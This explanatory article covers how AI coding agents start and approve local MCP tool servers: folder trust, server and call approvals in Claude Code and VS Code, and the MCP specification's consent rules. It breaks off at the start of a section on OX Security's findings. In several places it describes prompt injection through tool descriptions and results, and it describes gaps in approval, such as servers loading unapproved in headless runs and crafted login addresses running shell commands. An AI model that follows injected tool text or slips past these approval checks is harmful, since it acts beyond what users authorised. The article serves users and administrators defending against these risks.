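# Trust and approval for tools that connect AI agents to local machines

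## What happens on a computer when an AI agent connects to a local tool?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works through a task by repeatedly choosing an action and receiving the result. The model itself only produces text. To read a file, query a database or update an issue tracker, it depends on tools, which are functions that another program runs when the model's output calls for them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that AI applications use to discover and call tools offered by separate programs. Many of these programs run on the user's own computer with the user's permissions, so connecting one means running its code. AI applications commonly prompt the user for approval first. Vendors and security researchers disagree about how much that approval covers and how long it lasts.

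The host application is the program the user works in, such as Anthropic's command-line coding agent Claude Code, its chat app Claude Desktop or Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code). It runs the model (usually by sending requests to a provider's data centre), connects to tools and shows approval prompts. A tool server is a program that offers tools to the agent over MCP, and it may be just a small script on a laptop. A tool server is local if the host application starts it on the user's machine and remote if the host application reaches it over the network.

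The host application also contains a Model Context Protocol (MCP) client, which holds the connection to a tool server. MCP's *Architecture overview* assigns one client to each connection, so an editor with two tool servers contains two clients. Users never see them, and much documentation uses "client" loosely for the whole host application. The protocol's documentation also makes the host responsible for enforcing consent, which leaves each vendor to design its own consent prompts.

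Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 (ERP Today, *Anthropic Set to Donate MCP to New Linux Foundation Agentic AI Foundation*). In December 2025 it gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation's board decides on money and membership. The maintainers who ran the protocol before the transfer still decide its technical content, according to the Model Context Protocol project (2025). The project reported 10,000 active servers and more than 97 million monthly downloads of its development kits at the time, but these figures do not separate local servers from remote ones.

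### A database tool from start to finish

Suppose a team is building a web shop and wants its agents to look up orders in a test database. One developer adds a file named `.mcp.json` to the project's folder:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "orders-db": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "@example/orders-db-server"],
      "env": { "DATABASE_URL": "${ORDERS_DB_URL}" }
    }
  }
}
```

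The part under `orders-db` is a launch entry, which gives the command, arguments and environment that start a local tool server. The name `orders-db` is only a label, chosen by whoever writes the file. The command, `npx`, comes with the Node.js programming platform. It runs a published software package, downloading it first if the machine lacks it. The `-y` argument lets `npx` install the package without asking. The next argument is the package name, which is invented for this example.

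The `env` line sets an environment variable, a named value that a process receives when it starts. Here the value is the database's address, including a password. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code fills in `${ORDERS_DB_URL}` from each user's own machine, so the password need not appear in the shared file. GitHub's *Understanding MCP Servers* instead puts a placeholder user name and password directly in a very similar entry for a PostgreSQL database, but Microsoft's *Extending agents with MCP servers* advises against putting secrets in a project file.

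The host application gets descriptions of the tools from the tool server, because the entry doesn't include them. The server has to be running to provide them.

1. A developer opens the project in a host application, which reads `.mcp.json` and finds the launch entry. Up to this point the entry is only text. Claude Code asks for approval here in an interactive session, and GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, waits until the user has trusted the folder.

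2. The host application runs the command. **Code from the tool server runs for the first time at this step.** The operating system creates an ordinary process, a child of the host application, and `npx` may download and install the package as part of the same step. The model has not chosen any tool. The developer may not have typed a request yet.

3. The two programs begin to exchange messages. The host application writes to the server's standard input and reads from its standard output, the same text channels that command-line programs have used for decades. It can open with a request named `server/discover`, which returns the protocol versions and features that the server supports.

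4. The host application sends `tools/list`. The server returns a tool definition for each tool: its name, a description and the format of its input. The order database might return a single tool, `find_orders`, with a sentence on when to use it and fields for a customer and a date.

5. The host application combines the definitions from all its connected servers and places them in the model's context, the text that the model reads before it produces its next output. Claude Code by default supplies the tool names first and lets the model search for the tools it needs.

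6. The developer asks which of last week's orders are still unpaid. The model's output names `find_orders` and supplies a date. The host application intercepts this output, asks the user for permission if its settings require that, and sends a `tools/call` message to the server. The server queries the database and writes the rows to its standard output, and the host application adds them to the conversation.

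Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the part of the specification that covers this channel, requires every message to occupy one line and follow JSON-RPC, a common convention for requests and replies between programs. The server may write nothing else to its standard output. Log messages go to a separate channel, standard error, which the host application may ignore. These rules cover the messages between the two programs but do not restrict what else the server process does while it runs.

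Connections to older servers begin with a handshake named `initialize`, in which both sides agree on a version for the whole connection. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) described the removal of this connection state as the main change in its revision of 28 July 2026, and each request now carries its own version information. A host application that supports both generations tries `server/discover` first and falls back to the handshake if the server gives no recognisable answer. On a local machine, the server process still has to start before it can receive either message.

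That order matters for approval because a local server must run before it can list its tools. In the Model Context Protocol project's guide for Claude Desktop, the user writes a launch entry once, and the application then starts the server every time it opens. A developer who opens the application each morning therefore runs the database program even on days spent only on page layouts. The tool list also can't help a user decide whether to start a local server for the first time. A user who disconnects a server because its tool descriptions look suspicious has already run its code.

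The launch command can also run more than once in a session, because the specification recommends that the host application restart a server that exits unexpectedly. When the session ends, the host application closes the server's input, waits for the process to exit, and stops it by force if it does not. Claude Code allows half a second for this on macOS and Linux. Stopping the process does not undo anything it did. Files it wrote stay on the disk, and other programs it started may keep running.

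### What a local tool server can reach

A process that a user's program starts normally runs under that user's account. According to the guide for Claude Desktop, the server can therefore do anything with files that the user could do by hand. The guide's example is a file server whose launch entry lists two folders, the desktop and the downloads folder. This list is an argument passed to the program, and it restricts access only because the program's code checks it. The operating system would let the same process open the user's documents, browser data or source code, unless a sandbox (limits that the operating system or a container sets on what a process can reach) prevents it.

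Developers' machines hold many keys and passwords. Private keys for logging in to other computers, access tokens for code-hosting services and credentials for cloud accounts are often stored in ordinary files in the home folder, where a process with the user's rights can read them. The process does not gain administrator rights merely by starting, but on a developer's laptop the ordinary account can usually reach most of what is worth stealing.

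A local tool may also get the same secrets from environment variables. By default, a child process receives a copy of its parent's variables, though the host application can pass on fewer and the launch entry can add more. Claude Code guards against a related risk when a project's configuration names a remote server. It treats variables such as the user's Anthropic API key as empty in the server's address and headers, so that a shared configuration file cannot send the key to a machine chosen by whoever wrote the file.

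Without a sandbox or firewall, the order-database server can connect to the test database, any site on the internet, other machines on the office network, and services that accept connections only from the same computer. It can do this without a tool call. Microsoft's *Add and manage MCP servers in VS Code* warns that local servers can run arbitrary code on the machine, and Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* tells developers that a hostile server can execute any command with the privileges of the application that started it.

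The Claude Desktop guide also says that every action requires the user's explicit approval. That fairly describes the design for calls that pass through the host application, but not for everything the server process does. When the model requests `find_orders`, the host application can hold back the message until the user agrees. But the server's own code can open a file without any message passing through the host, so the host has no chance to ask for approval.

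### How a remote tool server differs

A remote tool server runs on someone else's computer, so its code has no direct access to the user's files or environment. The host application exchanges messages with it over HTTP, and the server receives what the application sends, including the arguments of each call and usually a token that identifies the user to the service. Some products connect to the server from their own infrastructure rather than from the user's machine, as Anthropic does when a user adds a remote server to Claude by its web address.

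The host application can also delay connecting. Claude Code has an optional cache for remote servers that the user has connected before. When the cache is enabled, Claude Code loads the tool list saved from an earlier session and connects only when the model first calls a tool.

A remote server can also affect the user's machine. Its tool definitions and results enter the model's context, just as a local server's do, and text in them can steer the model towards actions the user never asked for, a technique known as prompt injection. If the same agent has a local tool for editing files, instructions from a remote server may lead the model to change those files. A configuration entry for a remote server may also run something locally. Claude Code lets an entry include a helper command that produces login headers, and runs it in a shell on the user's machine when it connects, subject to a trust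 check if the entry came with a project.

### Where the configuration is kept

Host applications read launch entries from several places, and the place determines who receives them.

| Place | Examples | Who receives the entry |
|---|---|---|
| User | `~/.claude.json` for Claude Code; `claude_desktop_config.json` for Claude Desktop; the user profile in VS Code | One person, across projects |
| Project | `.mcp.json` in the project's top folder; `.vscode/mcp.json` | Everyone who copies the project |
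| Organisation | Settings that an administrator deploys | Every user the administrator covers |

Claude Code also supports a version of the user's own configuration that applies in only one project. Anthropic calls this "local scope", whether or not the tool server itself is local. According to Microsoft's *MCP configuration reference*, VS Code's own configuration format groups entries under `servers`, while the portable `.mcp.json` uses `mcpServers`. Tool servers can also come in plugins, which are packages of add-ons for a host application. Claude Code starts a plugin's servers automatically once the user enables the plugin.

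Anthropic ships copies of some tool servers inside Claude Desktop. An administrator can start one as a local process on an employee's computer just by adding an entry to the organisation's settings, without the employee installing anything.

If a project and the user's general configuration both define a server named `orders-db`, Claude Code uses the project's entire entry and ignores the user's. An entry the user made for only that project overrides the project's, and an organisation's entry overrides them all. A server name the user remembers may therefore refer to a different command in a different folder.

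Project configuration consists of the agent settings and launch entries stored in a project's folder. It spreads further than other configuration because of version control, the software programmers use to record and share changes. A repository is a project's files and the recorded history of changes to them. A commit is one recorded set of changes. A branch is a separate line of commits, where someone can work without disturbing the main version. A pull request is a proposal to merge one branch into another, usually after a colleague has reviewed the changes.

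Anthropic recommends committing `.mcp.json` so that everyone on a team gets the same tools. A new colleague who copies the repository has access to the order database without setting anything up. But if a developer changes the `args` line and a colleague merges the pull request, each teammate gets the new command the next time they update their copy. Switching to another branch or fetching a stranger's pull request to try it out can also replace the file. In each case, the user asked for the project's latest source code and received with it a different command for starting a program on their machine.

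## What does a user agree to when approving a tool?

A developer who copies the web-shop repository and asks the agent about unpaid orders may have to approve the project's folder, then the order-database server, and then the call to `find_orders`. These prompts can look alike, but they allow different things. Folder trust is a single approval that lets the host application load a project's configuration and work in its folder. Server approval lets the application start or connect to one named tool server. Call approval allows one use of a tool, or sets a standing rule that allows later uses. In some products, the user gives each approval separately, while in others, approving the folder also approves its servers.

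### Folder trust

VS Code calls this approval Workspace Trust. According to Microsoft's *Workspace Trust*, an unfamiliar folder opens in Restricted Mode, where the user can read and edit files but cannot run AI agents. GitHub (2026) listed letting users browse a folder before trusting it among the changes in that summer's releases. Restricted Mode also blocks the terminal, tasks and debugging, and it turns off some project settings and many extensions. All of these can run code that came with the folder. For example, the project's own `.vscode` folder defines its tasks, and a project setting can contain the path of a program for VS Code to run. A terminal's shell may also run files from the folder as soon as it starts.

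Saying yes turns on all of these features together. Someone who only wanted a terminal also gets the agents, and under the current rules the project's tool servers can also start. Microsoft advises trusting a folder if you trust the project's authors and maintainers. That is a judgement about people, and it also covers files they haven't written yet.

VS Code records a trusted folder by its path on disk and also trusts every subfolder. Microsoft suggests keeping reviewed repositories under one parent folder, `TrustedRepos` in its example, and unfamiliar ones under another. This reduces the number of prompts, but VS Code will then trust any repository the user later copies into `TrustedRepos`. VS Code also grants trust automatically when the user connects to a GitHub Codespace (a development machine that GitHub hosts) or attaches to a running Docker container.

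Claude Code shows its trust dialog when the user runs it in a new folder, and it records the answer under the folder's path in `~/.claude.json`. It applies a stricter rule to the helper commands that produce login headers for remote servers, which run only if the user has accepted the dialog for the project directory itself, not just for a parent folder. Before version 2.1.238, trusting a parent folder was enough in an interactive session, and Claude Code did not check trust for these helpers in a headless run (a run with no person present to answer prompts, as on a build server).

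When a user trusts a folder in the code editor Zed, Zed can download and start the project's MCP servers, according to its *Worktree trust*. Mistral's coding agent, Vibe Code, uses trusted folders to decide whether to load a project's configuration. Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions* lists permissions for individual tools as a separate control.

### Server approval

When a user approves a local server, they allow the host application to run its launch command. The tool list arrives only afterwards, so the launch entry is the main thing the user can inspect before deciding. According to the blog den.dev, older versions of VS Code ran a local server's command as soon as a user followed an installation link and clicked Install Server. Microsoft later added a dialog that shows the command before running it.

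Until the user answers Claude Code's prompt about a server from a project's `.mcp.json`, `claude mcp list` shows the server as pending approval and does not connect to it.

An approval can also come from a settings file. The setting `enabledMcpjsonServers` approves particular servers from `.mcp.json`, and `enableAllProjectMcpServers` approves everything in the file. This creates an obvious problem, because a repository could include a settings file that approves the repository's own servers. Anthropic deals with it by looking at where the settings came from:

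- Approvals in the user's own settings, or in settings that an administrator deploys, count even in a folder the user hasn't trusted.
- Approvals in a settings file that someone committed to the repository do not count until the user trusts the folder.
- The project's `.claude/settings.local.json` is meant for personal settings. Claude Code generally waits for folder trust before it applies approvals from this file, and uses Git to check that nobody has committed it.

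After the user trusts the folder, Claude Code can also read the approvals committed in it, so trusting the folder may amount to approving its servers. A `disabledMcpjsonServers` entry in any settings file still blocks the server it names, no matter who wrote the entry.

Claude Code cannot show the server approval prompt in a headless run, so it loads the project's servers without approval. The prompt therefore protects only interactive sessions. To keep a server out of an automated job, a user has to block it explicitly or choose different configuration sources.

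Signing in to a service gives access to an external account, and Microsoft distinguishes this authentication from trusting a server to start and from approving its calls. For example, a user who approves a remote issue-tracker server might then see a browser page for granting access to their issue-tracker account. Agreeing creates a credential that can remain valid after the user withdraws every approval in the editor.

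### The two layers in VS Code

VS Code has Workspace Trust for the folder and a separate confirmation for tool servers. During 2026, Microsoft changed its description of which servers need that confirmation.

In June 2026, Microsoft told users that they would have to confirm their trust in a server when they added it to a project or changed its configuration. The dialog linked to the server's configuration. If the user declined, the server did not start and the chat continued without its tools. Users who started the server directly from the `mcp.json` file saw no prompt, a gap that Microsoft documented.

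By November, the documentation had a different rule for project servers. Entries in `.vscode/mcp.json` and `.mcp.json` now inherit Workspace Trust, so they can start without another prompt once the user has trusted the project, according to Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code*. Only servers from other sources, such as the user's profile, may still prompt for separate confirmation.

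Suppose a colleague changes the package name in the `orders-db` entry, and the developer downloads the change into a folder they trusted months ago. Under the June rule, VS Code would ask for confirmation before starting the changed server. Under the November rule, the developer's earlier approval of the folder already covers the change. Microsoft advises users to review project entries, including other people's changes, before they trust a repository. That works for a new repository, but under the November rule, a developer who has already trusted the folder has to notice the change without a prompt. Anyone assessing a claim about whether VS Code asks about changed servers needs to know which rule the claim is based on.

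VS Code also has a setting, `chat.mcp.autostart`, that controls which servers it starts automatically when the user sends a chat message. This setting is a weak substitute for confirmation because it does not stop a Copilot session from starting servers the session manages itself.

### Call approval and "always allow"

When a call needs approval in VS Code, the prompt shows the tool and its inputs, and the user chooses Allow Once or Skip. Microsoft's *Use tools with agents* adds that users of Copilot sessions cannot correct the inputs in ordinary tool prompts or terminal prompts, so they have to skip the call and tell the agent what to change. Approving a `find_orders` call sends its inputs, a customer and a date, to the server but does not limit what the server's code then does with them.

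Running a tool and accepting its result can be separate decisions. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* explains that in VS Code's list of tool approvals, the user can separately allow a tool to run without confirmation and allow its results to enter the model's context without review. Results deserve their own check because they can carry prompt injection. This separation isn't available everywhere. When the agent in a Copilot session fetches a web page with the built-in tool, the user approves contacting the site but isn't asked to approve the text that comes back.

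An agent may make dozens of calls in one task, so users look for ways to avoid answering each one. Standing rules are the usual way. In a Copilot session the user can choose how much a rule covers:

- For a terminal command, the rule can cover the exact text or a prefix. Approving the prefix `npm run build` also approves that command with other arguments.
- For a web fetch, it covers one host. A rule for `https://example.com` does not extend to its subdomains or to the unencrypted `http` address.
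- For files, it can cover one file or a folder, with separate approvals for reading and editing. The folder option reaches up to the nearest parent Git repository, so a yes prompted by one file may open the whole project.

The user also chooses how long the rule lasts. An approval "in this Session" can take effect again when the user resumes the session, even after closing the window. "Always Allow" also applies in future sessions and after a restart. Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development* describes two further options, an approval that lasts for one project and a rule that covers all terminal commands. In VS Code's list, one checkbox approves every tool that a tool server offers.

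Copilot sessions also have permission levels, which can allow more calls than individual rules do. The default, Manual permissions, applies the user's rules and prompts the user about the remaining calls. Assisted permissions has a language model judge each call and prompts the user only about calls the model does not approve. Allow all removes the prompts for the session, and a separate global setting removes them in every project. Sessions in a separate worktree, a second working copy of the same repository, always use Allow all.

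A launch entry can also remove the prompts for tool calls. If an entry in VS Code's own format turns on the sandbox for a local server, VS Code approves that server's tool calls automatically, on the grounds that the server runs in a controlled environment. The same entry lists the files the server may write and the internet domains it may reach, so whoever writes a project's entry controls both the sandbox's limits and whether the user is prompted.

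Rules that require a prompt have exceptions too. In VS Code, setting a terminal command to `false` makes it require approval but does not block it. Copilot's runtime may also approve a read-only or sandboxed command before it checks the rule. Claude Code has a stricter rule for remote servers that it fetches through a user's claude.ai account. If an organisation sets one of these servers' tools to "ask", Claude Code prompts on every call, even in permission modes that normally skip prompts, and the terminal prompt has no option to remember the answer. In a mode that never prompts, Claude Code refuses the call.

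OpenAI's coding agent Codex offers three presets when it runs through VS Code's direct integration. With Default Permissions, it can edit the project's files and run routine local commands, but it asks before using the internet or reaching outside the project. Auto-Review keeps the same access but sends approval requests to an automatic reviewer. With Full Access, Codex acts without asking for approval.

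### The approval record

If an approval is meant to last, the host application has to store a record of it to recognise the same case later. This record can be described by five fields: who decided, what they approved, how the application identifies it later, where the approval applies and when it ends. The table shows these fields for three approvals from the web-shop project.

| Field | Folder trust in VS Code | Server approval in Claude Code | Call approval in VS Code with Copilot |
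|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The developer | The developer, in a personal settings file for the project | The developer, by choosing Always Allow |
| What they approved | Running code and loading configuration from the web-shop folder | Starting `orders-db` from `.mcp.json` | Running `npm run build`, with any further arguments |
| How the application identifies it | The folder's path | The server's name | The beginning of the command text |
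| Where it applies | The folder and all its subfolders | This project | Future sessions on the same machine |
| When it ends | When the developer withdraws trust | When the developer removes the approval | When the developer removes the rule |

None of these records has an expiry date. Their identifiers also stay the same when the contents change. The folder keeps its path after an update, and a server can keep its name when its command changes. An application could instead store a content hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, which changes if the contents change.

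The field that sets where an approval applies can matter a lot. If the developer had approved `orders-db` in their user settings, the approval would apply in every project. A stranger's repository could then define a server with the same name, and that server would already be approved even though the developer had not trusted the folder.

An administrator or software sometimes makes the decision instead of the user. An administrator can approve servers for a whole company. GitHub's *Internal MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Insiders* (2025) introduced a policy for the early-release edition of VS Code that could restrict developers to servers on their company's own list. At launch, the policy checked local servers only by their ID, so a different command under an approved ID would have passed. GitHub called this a known limitation and planned to compare the command path, arguments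 and environment variables as well. With Assisted permissions or Codex's Auto-Review, software makes some of the decisions, so a user who looks back at a completed call cannot assume that a person approved it.

### What the products store and when they ask again

Vendors revise these rules often, so each row gives the date of the documentation it describes.

| Product and decision | Date | What it stores | What leads to a new prompt | How to list or withdraw it |
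|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: folder trust | 22 Nov 2026 | An acceptance under the folder's path in `~/.claude.json` | Running Claude Code in a folder without trust | Find the folder's entry in that file |
| Claude Code: server approval for `.mcp.json` | 22 Nov 2026 | Approvals and refusals in settings | An interactive session with a server still pending, or a reset | `claude mcp list` and `claude mcp get`; `claude mcp reset-project-choices` |
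| Claude Code: call approval | 22 Nov 2026 | Permission rules that refer to tools by name | Any call to a claude.ai tool that the organisation has set to "ask" | Edit the rule in the settings file |
| VS Code: folder trust | 13 Nov 2026 | The folder's path in a list of trusted folders | No dialog by default; a new folder opens restricted, with a banner | Workspace Trust editor |
| VS Code: server approval, project servers | 2 Dec 2026 | No separate decision; they inherit folder trust | No separate prompt while the folder has trust | `MCP: List Servers` to see them; withdraw folder trust or disable the server |
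| VS Code: server approval, other sources | 6 Nov 2026 | A separate trust decision | A reset of that decision | `MCP: List Servers` and `MCP: Reset Trust` |
| VS Code with Copilot: call approval | 18 Nov 2026 | An approval for the session or a saved rule | In Manual permissions, a call that no rule, saved approval or runtime decision covers | `Chat: Manage Tool Approval` and `Chat: Reset Tool Confirmations` |
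| Codex inside VS Code: call approval | 18 Nov 2026 | One of three presets | Internet use or access outside the project, in Default Permissions | Choose another preset |

Agents running in the same editor do not necessarily share these records. Microsoft warns that a setting for one of VS Code's agent systems may not protect the others. Claude and Codex cannot enforce an organisation's Copilot controls, so VS Code disables both agents when those controls apply, unless an administrator permits them.

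### Withdrawing an approval

A developer who no longer trusts the order-database server, `orders-db`, in VS Code can disable it or withdraw trust from the whole folder. Disabling the server is less drastic, because withdrawing trust from the folder also means losing the agents and the terminal there. VS Code stores the choice to disable a server outside the shared configuration file, so colleagues can keep using it. The command `MCP: Reset Trust` would have no effect on `orders-db`, because the command clears only the separate decisions about servers from outside the project, and `orders-db` inherits its trust from the folder.

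Withdrawing folder trust can be confusing. If a folder inherits trust from a parent folder, VS Code does not show the usual Don't Trust button. The user has to find the parent in the list of trusted folders and remove it, which also withdraws trust from other projects that inherited it from that parent.

In Claude Code, resetting the project's choices makes the application ask again when it next needs an answer. A user who wants to keep the server out can block it by adding it to `disabledMcpjsonServers`, which applies in every permission mode and in runs that cannot show a prompt.

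In VS Code, users can change individual saved approvals for tool calls with `Chat: Manage Tool Approval` and clear all of them with `Chat: Reset Tool Confirmations`. Agent sessions on a remote machine keep their own approvals, so changing the settings on a laptop does not change what an agent may do on the remote machine, or vice versa. Someone who works on both has to check the approvals on each.

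Withdrawing approval for a tool does not cancel its credentials. When a user removes a remote server from Claude Code, Claude Code deletes its stored access tokens for that server but doesn't revoke them with the service that issued them. In its documentation, Anthropic tells users to run `claude mcp logout` before removing the server, which revokes the tokens if the service supports revocation. Microsoft also warns that resetting approval preferences leaves credentials valid.

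When an agent behaves unexpectedly, Microsoft advises users to stop the active request first and then check for background commands, other sessions and scheduled jobs that may still be running. Users then inspect what the agent changed and review the saved approvals and connected accounts. Repairing the damage is a separate task, which may involve restoring files or reversing a deployment through the service where it happened.

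## What does the Model Context Protocol require, and what does it leave to the application?

The MCP specification contains principles of consent, and its security guidance adds detailed rules for installing a local server from a link. Vendors decide most of the rest. For example, Claude Code and VS Code both use MCP but ask for approval at different times and keep different records of the answer, which the protocol permits.

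### How binding the consent rules are

The Model Context Protocol specification follows a convention common in internet standards, in which words such as MUST and SHOULD have defined meanings only when written in capitals. MUST marks an absolute requirement, and SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason after weighing the consequences.

The main consent rules use small letters:

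- Users "must explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations".
- Host applications must obtain explicit consent before they expose a user's data to a server, and again before they invoke any tool.
- Tools "represent arbitrary code execution", so developers must treat them with caution. They should consider descriptions of a tool's behaviour untrusted unless the descriptions come from a trusted server.
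- Users should understand what each tool does before they authorise its use.

The specification capitalises its requirement words only after these principles, where it states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and that implementors SHOULD build consent and authorisation flows. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the July revision that covers tool calls, also recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, but it does not prescribe how an application should ask. The November 2024 revision already made the same recommendation.

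Under the specification's own convention, a host application that calls tools without asking anyone breaks no binding rule, though it does go against the stated principles. A user who reads that an application "supports MCP" therefore can't infer that it will ask before each call.

The principles also don't define how long consent lasts. If a developer chose "Always Allow" for `find_orders` in March and the agent calls it in November, the developer consented before the call, but eight months earlier. The text neither prohibits relying on that consent nor requires the host application to check that the tool is still the same.

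These principles come from the June 2026 draft of the specification. The November 2025 revision has the same wording on user consent (Model Context Protocol, 2025). *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists the differences between that revision and the 28 July revision, and it has no entry on consent or on starting local servers.

### When a tool description counts as trusted

A tool definition can include annotations, which are hints about the tool's effects. In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) described four yes-or-no hints: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes can destroy something, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with outside parties. If a server omits them, the host application is to assume that the tool changes things, possibly destructively, and that it reaches the outside world.

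Hints like these could reduce the number of prompts, since a host application might let read-only tools run without approval and ask only about the others. But if the order-database server marks `find_orders` as read-only, the server's own statement is the only evidence, and a dishonest server can mark a tool that deletes records the same way. The specification therefore requires host applications to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

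The Model Context Protocol doesn't specify how a server becomes trusted. A developer who approved the launch of the `orders-db` server agreed to run its command. Each vendor has to decide whether that approval also makes the server's descriptions reliable enough to skip later prompts.

### Which rules a message can carry

A server can check that a `tools/call` request contains the protocol version and the host application's capabilities, and it can return an error if it doesn't support that version. None of the required fields records that a person approved the call. A field for this would prove little, because the host application would fill it in and could do so even if it had skipped the approval prompt. For a local server, the most consequential approval also comes before the application and server exchange any messages.

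| Rule | Wording | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Each request contains the protocol version and the host application's capabilities | MUST | The server, from the message |
| Requests over HTTP repeat the method and tool name in their headers | Required | The server or a company's network gateway, from the message |
| The host application obtains consent before it invokes a tool | "must" in small letters | Someone who examines the host application |
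| A person can deny tool calls | SHOULD | Someone who examines the host application |
| The host application shows the complete command before a one-click installation | MUST | Someone who examines the host application |
| The host application runs local servers in a sandbox | SHOULD | Someone who examines the host application or the running process |

As the one-click row shows, even a rule in capitals may leave no trace in the messages.

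### SEP-1024 and one-click installation

A one-click installation starts from a link or button, often on a tool server's documentation page. The link contains the server's configuration, including the command that starts it. When the user clicks, the browser passes the configuration to the host application, which may run the command immediately, as older versions of VS Code did. The user sees a button labelled with a product's name, but whoever wrote the link chose the program to run on the user's machine.

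Delimarsky (2025), in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, proposed a rule against this in July 2025. The document has the number SEP-1024; SEP stands for Specification Enhancement Proposal, the project's procedure for changing the specification. It applies to host applications that offer one-click configuration of local servers. Before such an application runs any command to install or configure one, it MUST:

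- show the exact command with all its arguments, without shortening it, and warn that the operation may be dangerous;
- require a deliberate act of approval, such as clicking a button;
- let the user cancel;
- stop if the user refuses or doesn't answer.

The ban on shortening launch commands matters because they can be long, and a dialog that cuts off the end may hide the harmful part.

SEP-1024 had the status Final on the Standards Track in the Model Context Protocol project's list of proposals on 28 November 2026, which means the project has adopted it. It changes how host applications behave but not the format of any message, and it lists no reference implementation that a vendor could copy or test against.

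SEP-1024 applies only to new installations. Delimarsky states that servers already installed continue to work as before, so nobody has to review a command that an application previously accepted silently. The proposal also fits project configuration poorly. A new colleague receives the `orders-db` entry through version control, not through an installation link, and installs nothing by hand when someone later edits its `args` line. VS Code's November 2026 rule that project servers inherit folder trust may be unwise, but it is hard to call a breach of SEP-1024.

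Delimarsky, who wrote SEP-1024, also lists the risks that remain: users may approve a harmful command despite the warning, attackers may write commands that look legitimate, and vendors may implement the dialog incorrectly. In the web-shop example, the dialog would display `npx -y @example/orders-db-server` in full, but even a careful reader would learn only the package's name and nothing about what its code does. Delimarsky acknowledged on den.dev that there are "a million ways to conceal a command", but argued that users must at least be able to see it before it runs.

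### What the security guidance adds for local servers

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* repeats the duties from SEP-1024 and adds that the dialog MUST clearly show that the operation executes code on the user's system. Most of its other provisions for local servers are recommendations. Host applications SHOULD highlight risky commands, such as those that ask for administrator rights or delete files, and warn about commands that access sensitive locations, such as the folder with the user's login keys. They SHOULD also start servers in a sandbox with few rights and let the user grant more as needed.

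The protocol requires an approval dialog but leaves optional the sandbox that would limit the damage if a user approved a harmful command by mistake. Sandboxing is harder to require because a database tool needs network access and a file tool needs files, so no single limit suits both. Still, the protocol relies mostly on users' ability to judge a command line, which many users lack.

The guidance also recommends that local servers communicate through standard input and output (stdio). A server that uses stdio has no network address, and only the program that started it can send it messages. A local server that uses HTTP listens at a network address on the user's computer, and a hostile web page may be able to reach it through the browser by a technique called DNS rebinding. Under the guidance, a developer who prefers HTTP should require an access token or use another channel with restricted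 access.

Approving a remote server can also lead to a command running on the local machine. When a remote server requires sign-in, it supplies a login page address for the host application to open in a browser. If the application opens the address through a command shell, the shell may interpret parts of a crafted address as commands. The user agreed to sign in to a service but never saw a launch command. Under the guidance, host applications MUST reject addresses that aren't ordinary web addresses and MUST NOT open any login address through a shell.

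### What changed for approvals in July 2026

The 28 July 2026 revision changed how a server asks the user a question during a call. Suppose the order database has a tool that deletes old test orders. When the host application calls the tool, the server returns a result marked `input_required` and a question, such as whether to delete 400 rows. The host application shows the user the question, then resends the original call with the answer attached. In earlier revisions, the server sent such questions as its own requests, which required an open connection.

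This makes confirmation practical for more services. In the release announcement by the Model Context Protocol project (2026), Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, said that Supabase's server keeps no connection state and so couldn't easily ask users for confirmation before. It can now ask them to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data. The feature can prevent accidents, but it only works if the server requests confirmation. A malicious server will omit the request, leaving the host application's own call approval as the only check on it.

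Akamai, a security and cloud company, concluded that the revision eliminates unsolicited server prompts and protocol session hijacking. The revision's text supports the claim about prompts, because a server can now ask the user a question only in its reply to a request. A host application that also supports older servers may still receive unsolicited prompts from them.

The revision removes protocol sessions, so nobody can steal a session identifier, but a similar theft is still possible. A server that has to remember something between calls now creates a handle, such as a shopping cart number, and the model passes it back with the next call. Model Context Protocol's guidance describes how someone who obtains another user's handle can act on that user's data if the server doesn't check whose handle it is. Servers MUST NOT accept possession of a handle as proof of identity.

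The host application was responsible for user consent before July 2026 and still is. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* claims that the revision shifts critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators. The claim is wrong about consent but partly right about remote servers, whose developers now design and protect the handles themselves. Even so, servers already assigned the session identifiers under the November 2025 revision, and the guidance for that revision already covered the theft of those identifiers.

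The revision also made some duties stricter. Host applications MUST now store each login service's credentials separately and never use them with another service. When a login service identifies itself in its reply, the host application MUST check that identity before continuing. These rules protect the sign-in to a remote server but do not cover the command that starts a local one.

Because each HTTP request now has the tool's name in a header, a company's gateway can block a particular tool without reading the rest of the message. A local server that uses stdio sends nothing through the gateway, so an administrator who wants the same control over `orders-db` needs the host application to provide it.

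Two features that affect approval are being phased out. Sampling lets a server ask the host application to run the user's model on a prompt that the server wrote. The March 2025 revision, as reproduced by the server directory Glama (2025), required the user's explicit approval for any such request. The opening page of the June 2026 draft no longer contains this rule, although sampling will keep working for at least twelve months. Roots, the other feature, lets a server ask which folders it should work in. The project advises developers to pass folders as tool inputs or in the server's configuration instead. The limit then holds only if the server's code enforces it, as with the folder list in the Claude Desktop guide.

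New features also raise questions about user consent. MCP Apps, an optional extension, lets a server display forms and other interactive elements inside a conversation, and Akamai warns that attackers could use these trusted interfaces to deceive users. According to the Model Context Protocol project's post on the release candidate, actions that begin in these interfaces go through the same consent path as tool calls. Model Context Protocol's *Posts* describes an experimental file-transfer extension, published in November 2026, in which the host application gets the user's approval before sending a file. If no user is present, the agent's policy determines whether the file is sent. In both cases, how well approval works depends on the vendor's implementation.

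### OX Security's findings and Anthropic's reply

In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported a group of applications that let outside input reach the command that starts a local tool server. That command normally comes from the user or someone on the user's team, but in these applications some or all of it could come from a person with no right to run programs on the machine.

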